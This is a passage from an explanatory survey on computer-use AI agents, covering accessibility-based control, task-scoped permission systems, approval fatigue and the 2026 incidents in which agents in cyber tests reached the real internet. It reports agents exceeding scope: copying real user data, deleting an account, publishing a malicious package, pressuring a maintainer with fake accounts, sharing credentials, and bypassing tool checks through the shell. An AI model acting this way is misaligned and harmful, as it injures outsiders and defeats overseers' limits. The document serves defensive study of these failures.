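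Benchmarks may understate this problem. In the newer collection, people demonstrating tasks touched icons with descriptions about 9 percentage points more often than the other icons on the screens they visited. An agent tested on the same steps would encounter fewer icons without descriptions than it might in other work.

Adding the tree to screenshots doesn't always improve performance either. *ProjGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 completed 59.0% of tasks with or without the tree, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 61.5% to 68.0% when the tree was added.

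Screenshots are available everywhere, and a strong model can do a lot with them alone. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) used them as the only input for its main tests across six platforms, because accessibility data can be incomplete or missing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. Claude and two other leading models beat people on Linux, but the best model result on macOS was more than 25 points below the human result.

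### What accessibility-first designs have demonstrated

Two designs from 2026 still put the accessibility tree first, and are meant to make actions more accurate and easier to inspect afterward. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) introduces a set of MCP tools that works mainly on macOS. The tools look for a target in the accessibility tree, then in text recognized from the screenshot, and use purely visual control only if both fail. They press buttons through the accessibility interface where possible, then check the result.

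On a set of macOS tasks, the tools raised Codex's success rate from 41.1% to 50.0%. The rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks where programs supplied good accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% on the others. This is reasonable evidence of better accuracy, although Liu and colleagues give no margin of error.

Their comparison across four agents is weaker evidence. Codex's score rose from 38.5% to 50.0%, and that of Goose, an open-source agent, rose from 41.7% to 43.8%. The lower figures are for the ordinary agent without the tools. The higher figures count a task as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three settings, including the ordinary one. Extra attempts would usually raise a score even if the tools did nothing, so Liu and colleagues rightly call the higher figures an upper bound.

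*LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes a similar layer for Windows. The layer turns a window into a short list of elements with identifiers, and the model requests an action on one of them, such as typing into the text editor labeled A2. The evidence is limited to small case studies, such as writing text in Notepad, and software tests of individual functions. Thota proposes comparisons with screenshot agents but reports no benchmark results. Thota acknowledges that the interface can change between observation and action, so the timing problem remains.

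Both designs should make an agent's work easier to audit. A log entry showing that the agent pressed Export in the accounting program is far more useful than one showing a click at position 512, 742. TACTILE also records which elements the agent could choose from, where the information about them came from, which action it took and how it checked the result. In a Zoom task that Liu and colleagues recorded as an example, the tools saved 11 snapshots of the interface, some with more than 400 elements.

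Neither project tested whether reviewers find mistakes or attacks faster with such records. The names in the log come from the program or web page, so if an attacker names a payment button "Export," the log will show "Export," and a reviewer would need a screenshot or the resulting transaction to discover the payment.

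## Fitting permissions to the task: CSAgent and measurements of unused access

A misled agent can do damage only with the access it has, and on an ordinary desktop it has far more than its task needs. Researchers have measured this excess and built systems that try to remove it. In tests, these systems stop most attacks or remove most of the unneeded access, but they also block some of the work users want done. CSAgent deals most directly with clicks, but it has so far controlled graphical programs only on Android.

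### How much of a computer a task uses

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of files and system calls available on an unrestricted machine with the number used by the agent Agent S3 and by a person doing the same tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. System calls are requests that programs make to the kernel, for instance to open a file or connect to a server.

The unrestricted machine gave access to more than 400 system calls and more than 100,000 files. The person and the agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

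These figures measure how much access goes unused, but not how much harm an agent could do with the access it uses. An agent that uses a quarter of the system calls still uses about 100, almost certainly including those that change and delete files. In the file count, a font and a tax return each count as one file. Neither figure covers the accounts a user is logged in to, and an agent can send an email from an open browser while using very few files.

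Huang and colleagues also turn such recordings into limits, somewhat like the learning mode of Microsoft's containers. They record which system calls, files and devices an application uses while a person operates it, then restrict agents using that application to those. Linux enforces the limits regardless of what the agent decides. Because a person makes the recording, a compromised agent can't widen its own limits.

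A person's recording can leave out something the agent needs, because agents also use tools that people don't, such as Python scripts and xdotool, a program that sends clicks and keystrokes. Huang and colleagues leave installing software and changing system settings to separate rules because the access these tasks need is so irregular. TClone is mainly a system for copying a running desktop quickly, so that an agent can try something and discard the result. Its tests measured speed and memory, but not how many attacks the recorded limits stop or how many tasks they break.

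Unused access matters partly because agents don't reliably leave it alone. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more privileged tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

### Why a click is hard to write a rule for

A recorded list restricts a program as a whole. For the monthly export, the list would have to include the company's books and the Reports folder, and an agent with that access can also delete entries from the books. Allowing the export but blocking the deletion requires rules for individual clicks.

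A command such as `del C:\Reports\may.csv` contains both the action and its target. A click contains only a position, and a click in the same place can save a file at one moment and delete it the next. Knowing the button's name doesn't settle the matter either, since OK agrees to whatever the dialog box asked. A useful rule needs to take account of four things:

- which element is at that position now
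- what the program does when someone presses it
- which data the action will affect
- whether the user wanted that.

In December 2025, Christodorescu and colleagues doubted that fine-grained rules could work for agents that operate computers. Existing systems suit agents with clearly defined tools, such as a tool that sends an email to a stated recipient. They called some agents, especially those operating computers, browsers and phones, "not amenable to such system designs." They also asked who would write the rules, since the user who gives the agent its task may know nothing about security. Anthropic's fixed app tiers avoid both problems by setting one rule for each type of program, but they treat every click in an approved program alike.

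### How CSAgent's rules work

Three months earlier, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had proposed a way around both problems. In their system, CSAgent, developers or administrators prepare the rules before any user makes a request. Each app comes with a file listing the functions an agent can trigger, and each function has a risk level. Normal functions, such as reading the system time, are always allowed. Dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, need special handling such as the user's confirmation. Conditional functions are allowed only if certain conditions are met.

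Those facts depend on why the user wants the action, which Gong and colleagues call the intent. Their rules for deleting a file look like this:

| Intent | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a designated temporary folder and old enough |
| Remove a specific file | The user explicitly mentioned the file, and it isn't critical to the system |
| Organize files in bulk | The files are verified duplicates or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

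Each rule names a piece of information, a condition it must meet and a hint to show if it doesn't. The action runs only if every rule for the intent holds.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete `old-budget.xlsx`, and a note in a shared document tells the agent to delete `ledger.xlsx` as well. The check would run roughly like this:

1. A language model reads the user's request, selects the intent "remove a specific file" and extracts the name `old-budget.xlsx`.
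2. The agent asks to delete `old-budget.xlsx`. The user mentioned this file and the system doesn't need it, so the deletion goes ahead.
3. The agent asks to delete `ledger.xlsx`. The user never mentioned it, so the first condition fails. CSAgent asks the user to decide or sends the agent the hint.

The permitted file name comes from the user's request, which the note can't change even if it misleads the agent. The same rule causes problems when a user says "delete the files listed in this document," because the names then come from a document that an attacker might control.

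Developers can write the rules by hand or have a language model draft them for review. Gong and colleagues prefer this to generating new rules for every request. When they had a model write rules for the same functions several times, the similarity between versions averaged only about 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical, even with the model's randomness set to zero.

### From a position on the screen to a function

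CSAgent treats programming interfaces, commands and graphical actions as different ways of calling a function:

| How the agent acts | How CSAgent identifies the function | What the rules are based on |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | Each tool call has its own entry | The tool's documentation |
| Command | Each command has its own entry | The command's manual |
| Graphical action | It finds the element at the target position and looks up its identifiers | The app's source code |

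For a tap on an Android screen, CSAgent captures the tree of interface elements and finds the one at the coordinates the agent gave. It then reads the app's package name, the element's class and its resource ID, which is a name the developer gave it in the code. It uses all three to find an entry in the rules file.

Those identifiers must be connected to functions in advance. A language model searches the app's source code for event handlers, the pieces of code that run when a user presses something. Another tool traces which further functions each handler calls. The rule for a Delete button therefore depends on what its code does, not on its label, so a misleading accessibility label alone probably wouldn't bypass the rule. But CSAgent isn't meant to resist a deceptive app, because Gong and colleagues assume that apps work as intended.

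CSAgent updates each piece of information as often as it is likely to change. It reads stable system settings when the app's rules load, and details of the user's request when a new instruction arrives. It updates fast-changing facts, such as the agent's recent actions, before every check. CSAgent looks up the element just before the action and applies the rules for whatever is at that position then, which should help when the screenshot is out of date.

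It is harder to tell which data a click affects. A tool call or command usually includes the file name, but a click on Delete doesn't, so CSAgent has to find the selected file some other way, perhaps from the agent's earlier actions.

### Where the check happens, and ways around it

CSAgent runs as an operating system service, and the software that hosts the agent requests a decision from it before every action. The agent can't get around a rule by persuasion, but Gong and colleagues assume that the hosting software always makes this request. If a permitted command starts a script, nothing in this arrangement requires a check before the script deletes a file. CSAgent therefore restricts an agent more reliably than training does, but it isn't a security boundary like a separate user account.

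Current products have a similar weakness. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks are built into individual tools, so an agent can use the shell to write a file that its file tool refused to write.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a design meant to close such routes. In its example, an agent is allowed to give someone read access to one code repository. The company guards the graphical dialog for granting access, but a command reaches the same settings through an unregistered path. The design translates every request into its effect (who does what to which data) and applies the same policy whether the agent clicks, runs a command or calls a tool. Each approval works once and only for the route the agent named, and software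 rechecks the current state just before the change.

Zhu and Wang tested a reference version with 60 routes, and an independent checker accepted all 3,464 recorded runs. The guarantee covers only listed routes, but an agent can write a new route on a desktop with a programming language installed.

### What CSAgent stopped and what it cost

Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, with 6.83% added delay and 9.33% fewer completed tasks on average. The three benchmarks behind these averages gave very different results:

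| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent | Effect on users' tasks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (programming interfaces) | 1.97%, down from 47.18% without protection | Completion under attack fell from 53.75% to 35.48% | 48.46% |
| AgentBench (commands) | 0.11% | Loss below 5% | Below 5% |
| AndroidWorld (graphical apps) | 1.21% | Loss below 5% | Below 5% |

The 99.36% comes from a geometric mean, which gives small values more weight. The ordinary average of the three attack success rates is 1.10%, so by that measure CSAgent blocked about 98.9% of attacks. On AgentDojo, more than half of the attacks failed even without protection, and CSAgent stopped about 96% of the rest. The average delay also looks like a geometric mean, because the 48.46% delay on one benchmark would by itself put an ordinary average of the three above 16%.

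Prepared rules still did better than the alternative Gong and colleagues tested, in which a language model wrote and checked rules before each action. That alternative let through 4.82% of attacks on AgentDojo and roughly doubled task time.

The drawback is clearest in AgentDojo's tasks for the chat program Slack. With CSAgent, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 18.10% of the users' tasks, compared with 64.76% without protection. Gong and colleagues explain that many AgentDojo tasks depend on information from websites or email, which they had marked as untrusted. They also ended a task the first time CSAgent blocked an action. In real use, some of these failures would instead be requests for approval, and the agent could continue if the user agreed.

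The graphical test was less demanding than one might assume from the figures. Gong and colleagues paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them and checked whether CSAgent refused, rather than attacking a running agent. This measures how well the rules catch obvious mismatches, but not how well they hold up against an attacker who looks for a harmful action that the rules allow. After one round of revision, CSAgent blocked every attack in the command and graphical tests, but these cases had already exposed gaps in the rules, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks.

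CSAgent partly answers Christodorescu and colleagues' doubt by showing that software can determine what a click means by tracing it from a screen position to an element and then to code. But it needs the app's source code, and Gong and colleagues tested the graphical method only on Android. A company that uses a closed-source accounting program on Windows would depend on the vendor to prepare such rules. The method also fails for programs without a useful accessibility tree.

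Developers write CSAgent's rules with help from a language model. This is a lot of work, since the Android apps needed about 150 policies each on average. A language model also still has to infer the user's intent from each request. Gong and colleagues offer a proof that CSAgent never runs an unsafe action, but the proof counts a conditional action as safe if it satisfies its rules, so it can't reveal a missing rule.

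For most desktop software today the doubt therefore stands, though mainly because vendors don't supply such rules, and less because clicks can't have them.

### Permissions computed for each task

It is also possible to leave the clicks alone and limit which tools and credentials the agent receives when a task begins. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a design with three parts, all of which must agree before the agent gets a permission:

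- **Role ceiling.** Each department has a fixed list of everything its agents may ever use.
- **Task classifier.** A small language model reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- **Prohibitions.** Fixed rules remove risky combinations, such as reading the database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows them for that department.

In the version Noyan tested, all of this happens before the agent starts work, so a prompt injection on a web page it visits later can't add a permission.

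Noyan trained the classifier on 500 synthetic tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, then tested it on another 100. Each permission was worth one to three points depending on its risk, and the main measure was the share of these points that each setup removed.

| Limits in force | Average permissions left per task | Risk-weighted exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0% |
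| Role ceiling | 11.5 | 27.9% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 2.4 | 84.4% |
| All three | 2.4 | 84.4% |

The difference between the second and third rows is a good reason to consider the task rather than the job title alone. But the score also rises when permissions the task needed are removed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The classifier alone withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%.

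Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. The classifier had to withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, which roughly means that nine in ten granted permissions were necessary. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that Noyan tested for comparison, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting. But it granted an unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same setting.

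The prohibitions added nothing as long as the classifier worked. To simulate an attacker who had bypassed it, Noyan applied them directly to the role ceilings. They reduced three departments' exposure by 11.5 to 13.6% but blocked 6 to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. The agents lost one permission only because the department's list also contained the other. Checking combinations as the agent uses them should avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

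All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle an attack. Noyan expects it to grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description. The permissions are also coarse. `database_read` covers both harmless and confidential tables, and it accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants at the recommended setting. Permission to operate a whole desktop program would be even broader.

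*PRISM* (2026) describes a more experimental method, which makes tools unavailable and checks whether an agent can still finish its task. The method reduced the potential damage from a hijacked agent to 15.9% of what full access would allow, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks.

### What tighter permissions ask of users

When a system can't decide whether to allow an action, it usually asks the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. None fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement without AI. They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust.

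Frequent prompts can lead people to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what would happen. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These reports can't show how often approvals go wrong in general, because people don't report the ones that go well.

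Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A user who keeps choosing "allow" may therefore be tired or in a hurry, and a product that treats those clicks as a lasting preference could grant far more access than the user intended.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether letting users write general rules in advance would solve this. The study had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

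| How permissions worked | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI reviews actions and passes some to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User sets a rule for each of four types of action | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They could choose "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

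Approval fatigue doesn't explain this result well, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of unrequested actions. Yan's sessions were probably too short to tire anyone. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt protected and looked less closely, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Some participants may have been happy with the extra help, since all 31 rule-writers who saw the prompt let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The difference from the AI-reviewed group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment.

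There has been less research on how wrongly refused actions affect users. Noyan's figures suggest that more than one task in five would stop for a missing permission, and someone would then have to grant it or do the work by hand. A person who has to do this several times a day has a good reason to widen the agent's access permanently. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents also look for another way to finish the task after a refusal, and on a machine with a mouse, a browser and a shell, they can often find one.

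## Test machines connected to the internet: the incidents of 2026

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents looked for ways around an obstacle in their exercise and ended up attacking real people and organizations. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. In August the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed another from its own testing. Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, while UK AISI had deliberately connected its machines to the internet.

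Both organizations meant the agents to run commands, but they misjudged the agents' network reach, meaning the outside systems that a machine can connect to. Network reach determined whom the agents' commands could affect, so a list of an agent's privileges is incomplete unless it includes the machine's connections.

### How Claude got out of four exercises

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises. The prompts described Claude as having no internet access, but didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours and didn't use the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's generally released models.

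Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about it until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The models found it in different ways:

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Way to the internet | What the model did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | An open path through the exercise network | Gained administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's personal information |
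| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | A direct connection from its test machine | Copied the real company's user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It settled on a plan that required a public software registry | Login details it found inside the exercise | Published a malicious package, then used credentials leaked by one company that installed it |
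| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Other machines in the exercise | Broke into outside systems and stopped when it recognized a real company |

Blocking outgoing traffic on the agent's own machine might have stopped only the Opus 4.7 runs. In an exercise about breaking into other machines, the block has to cover every machine the agent might take over.

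Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package before the registry removed it, about an hour after publication. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. Mythos 5 still obtained credentials from one of those companies and used them to open the company's database.

The affected organizations didn't report the incidents. Anthropic began looking after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment, and found the first three incidents among 141,006 runs. Of the three organizations affected, the two it could reach at first hadn't noticed anything. The fourth incident, from January, came to light in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

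### Anthropic changes its judgment

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). Claude's prompt described it as offline, so Claude could arguably have mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now sees two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

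The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often but attacked about as often as before. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

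Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In replays, proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

The internal research model had stopped by itself, so it looked best in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic is less worried about the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to give up eight times.

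These replays are imperfect because another Claude model invented the outside systems' responses and AI graders classified most of the results. Even so, they make the July explanation hard to defend for Mythos 5, whose behavior barely changed when the false premise became weaker. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise in any of the four incidents.

In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. This matters to anyone who relies on written limits, because a desktop agent can easily take hundreds of turns after reading its instructions.

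### Internet access by design

UK AISI's test ran from July 25 to 28, 2026. Seven models attempted exercises on two simulated company networks, in a total of 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent worked in a virtual machine with open internet access, so that it could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. The institute also had the developers' cyber filters switched off.

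In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that targeted real people or organizations or were otherwise outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful.

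No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but the machines didn't keep the agents apart, because all of them could reach the same public websites. Agents on isolated machines can still exchange messages through any outside site where both can write. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its account credentials in a public place for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

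Nobody was watching the runs live for this kind of behavior. General security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, when an agent used the Tor anonymity network, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days.

The setup contributed to the agents' behavior. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope, and no prompt told agents to leave outsiders alone. Yet some agents did the same things when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

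UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published on October 23, examines the models' role in the incident. It draws on experiments by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They replayed the attack on the software project in a simulation and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to indicate that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 generally said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

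Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even when they said an attack would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. An agent's correct answer to a safety question is therefore weak evidence of what it will do halfway through a long task.

### Which limits failed and which were missing

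Of the layers of limits on an agent, from training to network rules, the two cases left different ones open:

| | Anthropic's incidents | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges on the machine | Command execution, as intended | Command execution, as intended |
| Network reach | Supposed to be none, but actually the open internet | The open internet, as intended |
| Security boundary that failed | The network isolation, through misconfiguration | None; the virtual machines held |
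| Limits that were missing | A check of every path to the internet, a stated scope, monitoring that could stop a run | Rules for outgoing traffic, a ban on involving outsiders, monitoring built for the test |

Training did not restrain the agents in either case. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. An outgoing connection that was harmless with one model can become dangerous when a more capable model uses the same machine with the same settings.

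OpenAI's July incident had yet another cause. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the company's models got through a working barrier by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy, which was meant to give them software packages without wider internet access. A better checklist would have caught Anthropic's open connection, but probably not this flaw.

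### What the organizations changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. By August 31 it had adopted these rules for its own cyber tests and asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to them:

- The test machine has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection leads to the model, and testers confirm this before every evaluation.
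- The prompt states what is in and out of scope, as an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim that there is no access.
- Testers check that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look elsewhere.
- A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and ends a run that leaves its scope.

In its own tests, Anthropic also added a classifier that can block an action before it runs. In September it reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it also treated everything as simulated, based on the model's claims.

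UK AISI's cyber tests no longer have internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Staff now have to justify access for each evaluation. In August the institute said it was building finer network controls, which its other evaluations already had, and live monitoring that can block an action.

In October, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance for testing highly capable agents that extended the principle of least privilege to the network. The guidance, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, recommends a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for any connection the agent needs.

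A list of allowed destinations would not have been enough by itself. If UK AISI had let agents reach only the code-hosting site to download tools, the malicious submission could still have reached the maintainer. The gateway also has to separate reading from writing, or the testers have to provide a local copy of the tools. The software that does this becomes part of the boundary and can have flaws, as OpenAI's case shows.

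### What this means for graphical desktops

The agents in these incidents worked mainly through commands and other tool calls. Mythos 5 also appears to have used a browser, for instance to fill in a payment page. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts on several websites and got past four CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated programs. Apparently none of the agents operated a full graphical desktop with a mouse and screenshots.

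The incidents therefore can't show how often a desktop agent would behave this way. The models also had instructions to break into something, and the usual filters were off. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

An agent with only a mouse, a keyboard and a browser can create accounts, upload files and write to strangers. It can do this from a commercial cloud PC as well as a test machine, unless someone filters the outgoing traffic.

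An agent may be able to affect outsiders more easily from an office desktop than from a test machine. Mythos 5 spent much of its run trying to get an email address, a phone number and a registry account. An agent in an employee's session usually finds the email program open and the browser logged in, so it could contact the company's customers in a few clicks.

The agent needs very little network access for the monthly export from the accounting program. If the program and the Reports folder are on the same machine or the company's internal network, an administrator could block the public internet except for the connections that the cloud PC service and the model require. If the accounting program runs on a website, the agent also needs access to that site. With access limited this way, a mistake could still change the books but couldn't affect unrelated servers.
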